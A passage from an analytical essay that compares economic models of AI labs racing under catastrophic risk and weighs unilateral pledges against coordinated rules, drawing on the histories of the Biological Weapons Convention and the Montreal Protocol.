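Even the most drastic pledge achieves little more than a quarter of what the common rule does. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would have fallen to about 61%, so the pledge's direct effect is about 14 points and the effect of the rivals' response is about 4. The model doesn't include the usual kind of displacement, in which customers or staff move to the other labs. Most of the shortfall comes from how independent risks combine. The first lab to slow down lowers the risk by 14 points, but if the other two had already slowed to 0.06% and stayed there, the last one would lower it by about 34.

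Gan's formulas also imply that the pledge hurts the lab that makes it. At 0.06%, the lab arrives after 69 months, while its rivals arrive after about 20, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to around 1%. Even allowing for the lower risk of catastrophe, its expected payoff falls by roughly a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles. Under the common rule, all three payoffs would more than triple. This is close to a prisoner's dilemma. Gan concludes that a voluntary promise by all three labs to adopt the common share would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

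A milder pledge offers a much better tradeoff. A lab that cuts research to 10% arrives about ten months after its rivals, keeps a nearly 20% chance at the prize, and has almost the same expected payoff as before. The total risk still drops by 7 points.

Rivals might also respond by speeding up. Gan shows that, when the labs start out level and one holds back slightly, the others go faster if

Π/B < N(N − 2)

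When one lab falls back, each rival's chance of winning the prize moves closer to a half, where an extra month of lead changes the odds most. This gives rivals a reason to speed up. But each rival also expects more from the future, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and a reason to slow down. The second effect is stronger if the prize is large enough. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than 3B, and with four, only if it is worth more than 8B. Gan's baseline of three labs and a prize of 3B is exactly on the boundary, so a very small pledge leaves the rivals' speed unchanged. Nobody has measured the size of the real prize, so it is uncertain whether a modest pledge would make rivals speed up or slow down.

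### More safety research, or no secrets

Six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 committing them to safety controls and audits but leaving each free to choose its speed. Gan argues that such an accord will not slow the race, because every lab still gains as much as before by arriving early. It could lower the risk by getting labs to do more safety research, but they would use part of the added safety to go faster. If every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise the share they spend on other research from 50% to 75%, the most the rule allows. The risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if the labs also followed a common rule on speed.

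Publishing research matters more. Suppose every lab publishes all its capability findings as soon as it has them. No lab can then get ahead, so working faster doesn't improve its chance of winning the prize. Because the labs advance together, more research by one raises the danger at every lab and hastens everyone's arrival in the same proportion. Each lab then makes the same trade-off between danger and delay as the common rule, and total research falls to the coordinated level without anyone limiting it.

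Real publication would fall well short of this. Findings come out late, labs keep some of them private, and foreign rivals read them too. In Gan's model, catastrophe means a lab losing control of its own AI, so the calculation leaves out people who would use published findings to do harm on purpose. The result also depends on every lab publishing.

### How much depends on the chosen numbers

The 8.3% is largely an input. Gan assumed that racing labs devote 50% of their compute to research, calculated that a month's delay is worth 8.3% at that share, and then chose κ so that the labs would demand that much. The figure measures how strong the pull of the prize must be if labs race that hard, but it isn't evidence that they do.

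Gan also reports a version in which the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. A racing lab then demands 1.7% for a month's delay, about seven times as much as under the common rule. The common rule lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the baseline. Competition for the prize also explains less of the gap. If the prize stopped rewarding speed and nothing else changed, 69% of the gap would close, compared with 91% in the baseline. If each lab already had to count all the danger it creates, removing the contest would close only 20% of the gap in this version and 39% in the baseline. The contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects, so there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them.

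The model has no equilibrium in which labs race at 50%, whatever the value of κ, if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. With a period of nine months, for example, a lab whose rivals are at 50% does better either by slowing almost to a stop or by going as fast as it can. There is also no such equilibrium if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because then even labs with no prize to win would go faster than 50%. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk from AI at 5% to 10%. Those surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, for which the risk should be higher, but the baseline may still not apply to the views of many informed people.

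Gan's model also lets each lab choose only once, and the 27% figure depends on that assumption. A real company could slow down for three months, watch its rivals and speed up again, so it would lose less by trying restraint, and restraint would be easier to reward.

### Whether more rivals make things worse

In Gan's baseline, two labs put 11% of their compute into research and run a 53% risk. The risk rises to 75% with three labs and to 81% with four, which go at the maximum speed. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion about how the number of labs affects risk, and a more pessimistic one about pledges.

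Polborn combines a contest for a prize with the weakest-link rule. Each player decides how loosely to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe for everyone. Only the loosest player's choice affects the risk of catastrophe, so a player who is stricter than the loosest one gives up strength without making anyone safer, and would do better by loosening its restrictions. Polborn proves that all players therefore end up at the same level, even if they value winning very differently, and that the player who values winning most determines which levels are stable.

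A pledge by anyone else has no direct effect in this model, whereas Gan's lab at least removes its own third of the danger. A pledge strict enough to take a player out of the contest can even increase the risk. Polborn finds that the risk is highest with two competitors, provided that none of them values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe, because a little extra strength is less likely to decide who wins in a larger field. If players value winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, and the contest moderately favours the strongest, Polborn's formula shows the risk rising from 6.1% to 6.7% when one of three players withdraws. If the contest strongly favours the strongest, the risk with two players is 42%, even though they value winning just as little.

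Gan and Polborn disagree about the effect of adding competitors mainly because they model the hazard differently. Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are, so each new lab shrinks the share that any one lab controls. In Polborn's model, a player who becomes laxer than all the others controls all of the added danger, whether there are two players or ten. When Gan instead gives each lab its own danger, which doesn't shrink as others join, labs can slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

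More rivals are again worse under a third assumption. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that firms developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. In the model, once the market exceeds a certain size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

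The oldest of these models is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. As Polborn points out, all the other teams stop once one has succeeded, and only the winner's care decides whether there is a catastrophe. A careful team therefore protects the world only if it wins, and its care makes winning less likely. A pledge loses value in this model mainly because the team that makes it can lose the lead to a less careful one. Gan's model lacks this displacement. *Racing to the Precipice* also finds that more teams and greater enmity between them can raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill for winning.

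A pledge's direct effect depends on what happens to the labs that lose the race. If the first lab to succeed ends the race, restraint by a likely loser is worth little. If every lab goes on to run its own dangerous system, as Gan assumes, each lab's restraint counts separately. The second case looks closer to the AI industry so far, where several companies have sold comparable systems at once, but an AI powerful enough to stop its rivals would change that.

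### Labs that watch each other

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh drop the assumption that labs choose only once. In their model, two firms advance a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. Once the technology is dangerous enough, a firm whose rival has stopped prefers to stop as well. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past that point, because whoever stops first knows that the other will follow.

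This no longer holds when a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a long delay. The firm may then do best to keep going in the meantime, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. Faster news has a drawback too, because each firm would then prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Trust also matters. If each firm thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, they might either stop at once or race forever. A perpetual race between two reasonable firms becomes improbable only when trust is high.

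In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms can slow down and speed up at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and both firms are in danger whenever the leading one gets ahead of it. The result depends on how fast the danger grows:

- If the danger is low, the firms race, and no stable arrangement keeps them both at the pace of safety research.
- In a middle range, racing together and keeping to the safe pace together are both equilibria. This is an assurance game.
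- If the danger is high, the safe pace is still an equilibrium, but racing whatever the other does is not. A leader would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows.

In the middle range, a slowdown can succeed or fail depending on what the rival does next. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows as well, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has gained a short period of safety but lost its lead, and its payoff is 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. That loss is enough to make it race if it expects the rival to.

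Labs usually build and use new systems internally before releasing them, which gives a cheater time to build a lead. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range (strictly, when the danger also has a low enough ceiling), the firms can keep to the safe pace only if each would find out soon enough that the other had cheated. A promise to let outside evaluators see unreleased systems may therefore do more than a promise to go slowly, because the rival can then trust that it will notice any change of plan. This is compatible with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which more information raises the danger, because the two models deal with different information. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* learn how strong their rivals are, which can tempt them to take more risks, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals are doing while there is still time to respond.

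Gan's 27% is probably too low for rivals who can see a slowdown and are frightened enough to match it. It may be about right for rivals who feel safe or can't tell whether the pledging lab has slowed.

### Commitments with penalties

Few of these models include a punishment for breaking a promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds one to a race between two developers. Safe development costs more and takes longer, but a developer who wins by developing unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Before the race starts, the two can agree to develop safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept it. If one of them then breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution can punish the violator by slowing it down. A developer who never agreed is not punished for developing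 unsafely.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of developers who tend to copy whoever does well. When unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is below 33%, the developers as a group are better off being unsafe. If it is above 78%, safe development spreads by itself. Between those two levels, they would all gain from safety but drift away from it if nobody can punish unsafe development.

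In the lower part of this middle range, the most successful strategy is a conditional pledge with a penalty. A developer offers an agreement, acts safely if its rival accepts, punishes the rival for cheating, and acts unsafely if the rival refuses. Developers who act safely whatever their rival does, in effect making a unilateral pledge, become the most common type only when the risk is high. The conditional strategy does better at lower risks because a rival who refuses to agree gains no advantage over a developer using it. But penalties must hurt the cheater much more than the punisher, or developers who sign and then cheat start to appear.

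Two assumptions make these results more optimistic than Gan's. The first is that a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk, whereas Gan's catastrophe destroys all three labs. So when Han and colleagues call unsafe development better for the group, they leave out harm to the public and the careful rival. The second is that there are only two developers, so a lab with a conditional pledge punishes only the rival who refuses. With five, a lab that answers one reckless rival by becoming reckless also endangers the three that kept their pledges.

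### When every actor means well

In all these models the labs take risks because they want to win. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that removing the rivalry would not remove the problem. Suppose ten actors care only about the common good, and any of them could do something that is in fact harmful, such as publishing how to make a dangerous virus. Each judges the matter independently and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

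1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ = 40%

The formula is the same as for independent risks, with errors of judgement in place of accidents. Nobody has to be biased, and the average of the ten opinions may be very accurate, but the most optimistic of them decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*). They also give the example of Australia, which had almost no wild rabbits before 1859, although many people could have released some. That year, a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, expecting them to do little harm.

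Suppose ten actors each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly going ahead with a harmful act, so the risk that at least one does is 40%. If one of them promises never to go ahead, the risk falls to 37%. If five promise, it is still 23%. The true gain is probably smaller, because actors who think the act is a good idea are the least likely to promise not to do it. If all ten rely on the same evidence, however, their errors are not independent, and the chance that at least one goes ahead may be much closer to 5% than to 40%.

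Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which an actor in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. One of the three ways they describe is for the actors to pool their evidence and arguments, though this is sometimes impractical, may spread the dangerous information, and may not end in agreement. Another is for each actor to correct privately for the curse by asking what the act is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful, though few people could calculate this for a real decision. In one of their examples, where the typical error is 1, an actor should go ahead only if its own estimate of the benefit exceeds 0.54 when there are two actors, and 1 when there are four.

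The third way is to defer to the group without changing one's opinion, or to "comply in action, defy in thought". The actors might follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or each imagine its result. Letting the tallest person decide would also remove the bias towards action, but it would expose everyone to that person's mistakes. American microbiologists used a better method in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

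Holding a vote requires deciding who gets one. A vote among only those still able to act may leave out some of the most cautious actors, who stopped developing the means to do it because they thought the act harmful. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt whether a country that intends to go ahead whatever the result should have a vote.

Doing nothing is not always the cautious choice either. The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when everyone must consent, because the most pessimistic member can block something good. A treaty that takes effect only when every country has ratified it has this weakness, and so does a promise to slow down only if every rival agrees.

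The main objection is historical. Many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, though most others with access to the papers would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises their admission that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, that a vote among everyone affected might have supported Ellsberg, and that earlier societies were so hostile to independent action that the curse may have offset a worse bias.

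The objection is reasonable for leaks and scientific heresies, where society can usually tolerate a mistake. It is much weaker for an engineered pathogen or an AI its makers cannot control, because one misjudgement could outweigh the gains from many successful acts of defiance.

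## The American renunciation of biological weapons and the Soviet response

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence, such as work on vaccines. He asked for nothing in return, and few states have made so complete a pledge about a working weapon on those terms. The Soviet Union, America's main rival, later signed a treaty banning the same weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

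### Why the Americans wanted to stop

Nixon had ordered the first full review of the subject in over 15 years (Public Papers of the Presidents, *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, 1969). The review found little military reason to keep biological weapons. Germs take days to make anyone ill, and the weather can ruin an attack. Lewis still considers them as likely to infect the attacker as the enemy (*Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, 2026). The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled the president saying he would answer one with a nuclear strike.

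Others rated the weapons more highly. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had shown that a single aircraft could spread an infectious agent over a very large area. *Biohazard*, Alibek's memoir of his years as a senior scientist in the Soviet programme, calls biological weapons cheap, easy to make and easy to use. If the weapons did work, the United States had even more reason to discourage them. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the White House, argued that a country with a nuclear arsenal had nothing to gain by pioneering a cheap way for poorer countries to kill on the same scale.

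For these reasons, the price of care was close to zero for the United States, whatever the Soviet Union did.

The November announcement left the status of toxins unclear. Toxins are poisons that living things make, but they can't multiply or spread from person to person. The army wanted to keep them, but a factory that grows bacteria for their toxin looks much like one that grows bacteria as weapons, so an exception would have made the main promise harder to believe. In February 1970 Nixon gave up toxins as well. The CIA did not comply, and in 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that it still had about 11 grams of shellfish poison, enough to kill thousands of people.

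### A treaty without inspectors

By then Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, whereas earlier talks had always combined them with chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but changed its position in 1971, and the two superpowers then negotiated the final wording, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The United States was already destroying its stocks.

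The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban also covers weapons and equipment for delivering them. The treaty does not provide for inspectors.

Because Nixon stopped first and set no conditions, he could no longer trade the American programme for inspections. The Soviet government probably would not have agreed to that trade anyway, since it had resisted intrusive inspections throughout the nuclear talks of the 1960s. American officials could accept a treaty they had no means of checking because it only required the United States to do what Nixon had already decided to do. If he had held out for inspections, both programmes might have continued and there might have been no treaty.

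### The Soviet programme after the treaty

Soviet scientists had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. Within about two years of signing the convention, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that hid much of a new, larger programme. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, run under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and two ministries. Western governments learned the programme's full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

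A large clue to the Soviet program had come much earlier. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980, but Meselson, among others, found the meat explanation plausible for years. In 1992 he took a team to the city to work out where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, and animals had died in villages farther along the same line. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores might have caused the outbreak.

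In May 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, said that the military had caused the outbreak. That year Russia also acknowledged, in a declaration under the convention, that an offensive programme had run until March 1992. Physical evidence supports the admission. The Soviet Union had built an anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan after the Sverdlovsk accident, and American-funded crews later dismantled ten 20,000-litre fermenters there. Russian officials nevertheless went back to denying that the Soviet Union had produced such weapons, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012).

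The Soviet programme's existence and its breach of the treaty are well established, but much of the detail depends on the memories of former employees. Alibek is the main source for the claim that workers at Sverdlovsk restarted the machinery without replacing a filter, and he also repeats a colleague's figure of 105 deaths.

### Why the promise did not reassure Moscow

Alibek writes that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans had only hidden their work better. By his account, he changed his mind in December 1991, when he joined a Soviet delegation touring former American weapons sites and found them abandoned or put to other uses.

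American intelligence may have encouraged the Soviets' false belief that the United States had never stopped its biological weapons programme. In the late 1960s the United States ran a deception campaign implying that it had a secret programme. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff discussed such an operation in *Polyakov's Run* (2000), and in the subtitle he questioned whether the deceivers were "a little too clever". Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, call the campaign "a horrendous mistake". They think it may have reinforced what the Soviets already believed, as summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They also suggest that the false belief may have led to the great expansion of Soviet anthrax production.

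Both claims are uncertain. Leitenberg and Zilinskas learned far more from interviews than from declassified official records, and people who spent their careers making illegal weapons have a reason to say they thought the other side was doing the same. Most of them also did not make the main decisions, which Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes to the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest committee. Alibek joined Biopreparat as a young doctor in 1975, so his memoir is good evidence of what the staff believed but weak evidence of Leonid Brezhnev's views.

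The expansion has other explanations. Several memoirs describe how the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons, an argument that also brought money to a neglected science. The treaty also had no inspectors, so the Soviet Union could be a party to it and still have the weapons.

If Soviet leaders expanded the programme because they thought the Americans were cheating, they were in something like an assurance game, and better evidence might have stopped them. If they wanted a secret monopoly, they were in a prisoner's dilemma, and a more convincing American promise would not have helped and could even have made cheating more attractive. The surviving evidence can't settle which motive was the real one. The deception campaign probably did some harm, but it's hard to believe it accounts for a programme of some fifty institutes.

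The Soviets also had some reason for their disbelief. A president who intended to keep the weapons would also have wanted Moscow to think he had given them up, so the announcement alone proved little, as Aumann's argument implies. The Americans did destroy their stocks and turn over much of Fort Detrick, their main germ-weapons laboratory, to cancer research. But the Soviet government was hiding its own programme behind a pharmaceutical organisation, and it knew that a country could close one weapons laboratory while running another elsewhere.

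### What the renunciation was worth

The direct effect of the American renunciation was to end a large weapons programme, along with the risk that someone would use, steal or accidentally release what it made. Infections had killed three people who worked at Fort Detrick. There was little of the usual displacement of work to rivals, since the Soviet agency Biopreparat did not hire the scientists who lost their jobs in Maryland.

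But the renunciation itself left most of the danger in place. If, for illustration, the American programme had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in some period and the Soviet one a 10% chance, ending the American programme would lower the combined chance from 10.9% to 10%. The American closures could not have protected anyone at Sverdlovsk.

The renunciation had mixed effects on other states. It removed one of the two great powers' reasons to resist the British proposal, though it did not create that proposal. The resulting treaty had 189 members by 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings for two decades, gives it a major part of the credit for biological weapons never becoming widespread. That is plausible, though the weapons' military drawbacks must deserve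 some credit too, and South Africa ran a secret programme in the 1980s while it was a member.

The pledge seems to have been well worth making, even though it failed to change Soviet behaviour. The United States gave up almost nothing by making it, and it helped produce a rule that most countries appear to have kept.

### What members can check

The convention gives its members few ways to collect better evidence. A member that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. But any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, and three of them (the Soviet Union, the United States and, earlier, Britain) ran the largest known programmes of the Cold War era.

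Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, alleging that the United States and Ukraine were doing military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Both governments denied it. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while three Security Council members voted against and ten abstained. Arms Control Today (2024) lists the Russian charges among the events that led the convention's members to resume discussing verification.

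Members also agreed in 1986 to exchange annual declarations on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they added vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. Only about half the members have submitted one in recent years. Nobody is responsible for checking whether the declarations are true, and the Soviet Union filed them in the late 1980s while still running its secret programme.

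Even a large inspectorate would find the work hard. No instrument can detect a freezer full of anthrax from outside the building, whereas scientists can measure ozone-destroying gases in the open air. A weapons laboratory can be small, and because bacteria multiply, a state can destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it from a vial. The equipment is also dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and military uses. Lewis reports that earlier negotiators even considered restricting breweries, because a vessel that ferments beer can also grow bacteria.

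Compliance is also hard to verify because the treaty defines what it bans largely by purpose. A defence laboratory testing a vaccine may need to grow the same dangerous germ as someone preparing an attack. Inspectors can count fermenters and take samples, but they have to infer the owners' intentions.

### The visits of the 1990s

In September 1992, Russia, the United States and Britain issued a trilateral statement that allowed each side to visit the other's non-military biological sites at any time, take samples and interview staff. Visits to military sites were to follow once the three had agreed on rules.

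Western teams went to several former Biopreparat sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited sites in the United States and Britain, including facilities of the American drug company Pfizer. Visitors on each side found things that worried them, which their hosts explained away, and the statement had no procedure for deciding who was right. The Western governments wanted access to the Russian military institutes, which they thought were central to the old programme. Russia insisted on equal access to Western military and commercial sites, including some outside the two countries. The effort had ended by about 1996, and no Western team had inspected the military institutes.

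Russia's insistence on equal treatment was a convenient way to stall, but it also had some logic. If Soviet officials had sincerely believed that the Americans were hiding weapons work inside private companies, they would have wanted to inspect those companies too. But Pfizer had good reason not to show foreign officials how it made its drugs.

*Russia Biological Overview*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, finds considerable uncertainty about whether Russia ever fully dismantled the biological weapons programme it inherited from the Soviet Union. The US State Department has gone further in recent years, assessing that Russia has an offensive programme.

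### The protocol the United States rejected

From 1995 to 2001, members of the convention negotiated a protocol that would have bound all of them to the same checks. Each country would have declared its most relevant laboratories and factories and accepted occasional visits to them. A member that suspected a violation could also have asked a new international organisation to investigate, including at undeclared sites.

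In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no rewording would fix it. Its negotiators argued that a country that was cheating would leave a weapons site off its list, or clean it before inspectors arrived, so a visit might create false confidence. They also said that honest countries would expose their defence research and their companies' trade secrets. American drug companies had lobbied hard on this second point.

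Supporters, including the European Union, replied that the protocol could be useful without catching every violation. A government that had to declare its sites, keep its account consistent and worry about a surprise investigation would find a programme the size of Biopreparat much harder to hide. Refusing an investigation would also give other governments reason to suspect a violation.

Iraq's experience after the 1991 Gulf War gave both sides evidence. UN inspectors had powers far beyond anything in the protocol, yet they needed four years to get Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons. They succeeded largely because they traced imports of far more bacterial growth medium than Iraq's hospitals could have used. Checks can work, then, if inspectors have time, trade records and the right to keep coming back, but the protocol offered much less than that.

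The American government had a further reason for caution, which became public that September when *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet to study the threat. Officials considered this defensive and therefore legal, but other governments might have disagreed if they had found it in an inspection. The protocol would probably have missed a small, careful programme, but it would have had a fair chance of making a large one riskier to run. Because the Soviet violation had been a large programme, the protocol's supporters had the better argument on this point, though it would have placed a real burden on honest countries.

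### The working group and the AI proposal

Talks on verification then made little progress for two decades. In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification on its agenda again. On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump surprised diplomats by promising the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

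The promise took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on The Trench, a specialist blog on chemical and biological weapons, reports finding no government document that explained it. A month later the United States (2025) told a UN committee that it wanted modern tools for enforcement and verification but did not say what they would be. Russia had called the idea "brilliant", and Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged other countries to seize the political opening and worry less about the details.

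On 15 December 2025 the American delegation held an event in Geneva to explain its proposal. The senior official there, Thomas DiNanno, suggested that AI could help countries fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, from which a buyer might assemble a dangerous virus. He mentioned verification in the last paragraph of his speech but did not connect it with AI. The speakers sidestepped questions about how anyone would know that such a system worked.

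AI could plausibly speed up some of the work of verification. Georgetown Security Studies Review points out that AI can analyse more data, faster, than human analysts can. But most of the useful data would have to come from the states under suspicion. Inspectors would also still have to check whatever the AI flagged. Suppose a system monitored 5,000 laboratories, one of which was making weapons, and flagged 99% of illegal laboratories and 1% of legal ones. It would most likely flag the illegal laboratory and about 50 legal ones, and inspecting them would require the consent that the protocol was meant to secure in advance.

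The working group missed its target of finishing in December 2025 and received three more weeks of meetings in 2026. By the secretariat's count, delegations had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report by the end of the August session. The draft would set up mechanisms for scientific advice and for cooperation in peaceful biology. It would also set up another working group, open to all members, on compliance and verification, so even if the whole draft were adopted, more talks would have to come before any verification.

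The remaining issues were difficult. The United States questioned wording about legally binding measures, and Iran and Russia had objected to the direction of the draft in earlier sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a deep split over export controls. Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others want to keep the right to refuse sales that might contribute to a weapon. CBW Events' daily accounts of the August session do not mention an American AI verification system.

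The group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the delegates that the convention still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The delegates had five days to finish the report, and under the group's consensus rule any one of them could block it.

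## The ozone treaty: trade penalties, minimum participation and measurement

The biological weapons treaty gives its members no reliable way to detect cheating and no agreed penalty for it. Governments that wanted to protect the ozone layer eventually wrote a treaty that threatened non-members with a trade ban, and scientists could measure the treaty's effects in the air. But these governments, too, began with unilateral pledges.

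In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. This ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and plastic foam. The gases stay in the air for up to a century, and a tonne does the same damage whoever releases it, so the summation rule applies.

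### Banning the spray can

Sweden was the first country to ban CFCs in aerosols, in January 1978, and Canada, Norway, Denmark and the United States followed, according to Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018). The American ban exempted some medical sprays and insecticides, and in *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), EPA put off any decision about refrigerators and air conditioners. Spray cans were an attractive target because they accounted for about 62% of American use of the two main CFCs in 1974. Bohm also judged, in *Controlling Refrigerant Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons*, that banning them did little harm to consumers or jobs.

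The UN climate secretariat has published sales of these two gases in UNFCCC's *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) and UNFCCC's *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002). The figures probably miss some producers, but the trend is clear. In thousands of tonnes, the two together come to:

| Use | 1976 | 1982 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | 432 | 208 | 225 |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 155 | 180 | 247 |
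| Foams | 112 | 177 | 291 |
| Other | 52 | 34 | 44 |
| Total | 751 | 599 | 807 |

Total CFC sales fell by a fifth in six years, then rose past their starting point. Spray cans still used only about half as much as before, but foam and refrigerator makers had more than made up the difference.

The bans were still worth having. If spray cans had gone on using 432,000 tonnes a year, the world would have bought about 2.1 million tonnes more between 1977 and 1987, which is over two and a half years of sales at the 1987 rate. Under the summation rule, that saving counts in full, whatever foam makers did. The bans didn't cause all of it, though, because spray-can sales had already dropped by 19% in 1977, before any of the bans began. Most of the growth in foams would presumably have happened without the bans, although producers with spare capacity had a strong incentive to look for new customers.

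Acting early also put the United States at a disadvantage later. The 1987 treaty measured each country's cuts against its 1986 use. Pacific Northwest Laboratory pointed out in a study for the US Department of Energy that other countries could make their first cuts just by restricting spray cans, which the United States had already done. An actor that expects a common rule to measure cuts from current levels therefore has a reason to delay a unilateral pledge.

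Such pledges have done worse where restraint is expensive. After a conference in Toronto in 1988, Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. None did, as the economist Scott Barrett notes in his 2008 paper *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*.

### What governments agreed in Montreal

In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required members to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by 1998. Later amendments replaced these limits with a ban, which took effect in 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for poorer ones.

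The Protocol limits consumption as well as production. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country can't meet its limit by closing a factory and buying the same gas abroad. Barrett argues that this reduced what he calls leakage, a form of displacement in which production moves to countries outside the treaty.

The treaty bound nobody until enough countries had joined. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, it would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional bodies had ratified it and they accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. Otherwise, it would take effect 90 days after they met both conditions. Because of the consumption threshold, eleven small countries could not have started it, and no early signer risked having to cut alone.

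Members also agreed to stop trading CFCs, and products that contained them, with countries outside the treaty. They had planned to extend the ban to goods made using CFCs, such as electronics cleaned with them, but their experts found this impractical.

Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 members added a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the "agreed incremental costs" of switching to other chemicals. By 2009 it had received more than $2.5 billion (Barrett, 2009, *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*). China and India joined only after members had agreed to create the fund. The trade ban alone had evidently not been enough to bring in two countries with large home markets and plans to put a refrigerator in every kitchen.

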